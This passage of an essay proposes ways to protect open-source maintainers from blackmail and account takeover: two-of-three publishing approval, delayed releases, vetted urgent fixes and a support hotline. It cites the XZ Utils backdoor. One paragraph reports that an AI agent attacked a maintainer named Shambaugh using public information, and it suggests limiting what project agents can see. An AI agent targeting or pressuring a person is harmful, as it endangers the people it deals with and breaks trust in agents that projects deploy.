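Adding a person who can publish alone nearly doubles the exposure. Requiring any two of three people to agree before publishing reduces it by about 85% compared with a single maintainer, and projects can still publish most of the time. But the calculation assumes all three are honest until someone threatens them. An established software foundation could supply a reviewer whose identity it has verified, so a busy volunteer doesn't have to choose among strangers on a mailing list.

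Many small projects will never find three people, but they can delay releases instead. After the maintainer submits a new version, the registry waits several days before distributing it, so that automated tools and outside reviewers can examine it before companies install it. If someone has forced the maintainer to submit the code, the delay also gives the maintainer time to warn the registry privately. The blackmailer therefore cannot be sure that compliance will produce a working attack.

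The delay protects users only if someone finds the malicious code before it ends. In September 2025 attackers took over a maintainer's account and published malicious versions of several popular JavaScript packages. The community found and removed them within a few hours, so a one-day delay would have protected most users. The first altered version of XZ Utils was public for 34 days before Freund's announcement, so a week's delay would not have helped. Freund found the problem by running the new software. If every company waits, nobody will be looking for problems, so some of the companies that depend on the software should pay people to test it during the delay.

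Urgent security fixes can't wait a week, but an attacker could label a malicious release as urgent. A registry could let an urgent release skip the one-week delay if a second person from a foundation or a major Linux distributor confirms the flaw and reads the change. If nobody is available to do this, companies could switch off the vulnerable feature until someone is.

Self-disclosure does little for a volunteer, because the people whose reactions matter are usually family, friends or a day-job employer with no role in the project. A maintainer who trusts a colleague can still ask to have their own publishing rights suspended without explaining why. Amnesty is also limited, because no single organisation can forgive what a maintainer has done. A foundation could promise not to expel someone who reports publishing bad code under threat, and a registry could agree to restore their account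 later, but neither could prevent a prosecution.

Limits on AI agents also offer only partial protection. The agent that attacked Shambaugh used public information, which no access rule would have hidden from it. A project can at least keep its own agents away from maintainers' private messages and unpublished reports of security flaws. An agent that reviews a proposed change needs the code and its tests, but not personal details about maintainers, such as the reason for an absence.

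Maintainers most need an outside organisation they can call. In April 2024, after the XZ backdoor was discovered, the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation warned that OpenJS had received similar messages asking it to give strangers control of a project. Such organisations can recognise a pattern that looks like ordinary rudeness to a single volunteer. None appears to advertise a service for maintainers who are being blackmailed.

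A useful service would answer calls at any hour, connect the caller with an independent lawyer or counsellor, and find a temporary replacement for them. It could ask the registry to hold the project's releases without learning what the blackmailer threatened to reveal. PyPI, the main registry for Python software, can already quarantine suspicious projects, which is a similar technical step. Registries should also hold some ordinary releases at random for a day or two, so that a delay doesn't reveal that someone has asked for help.
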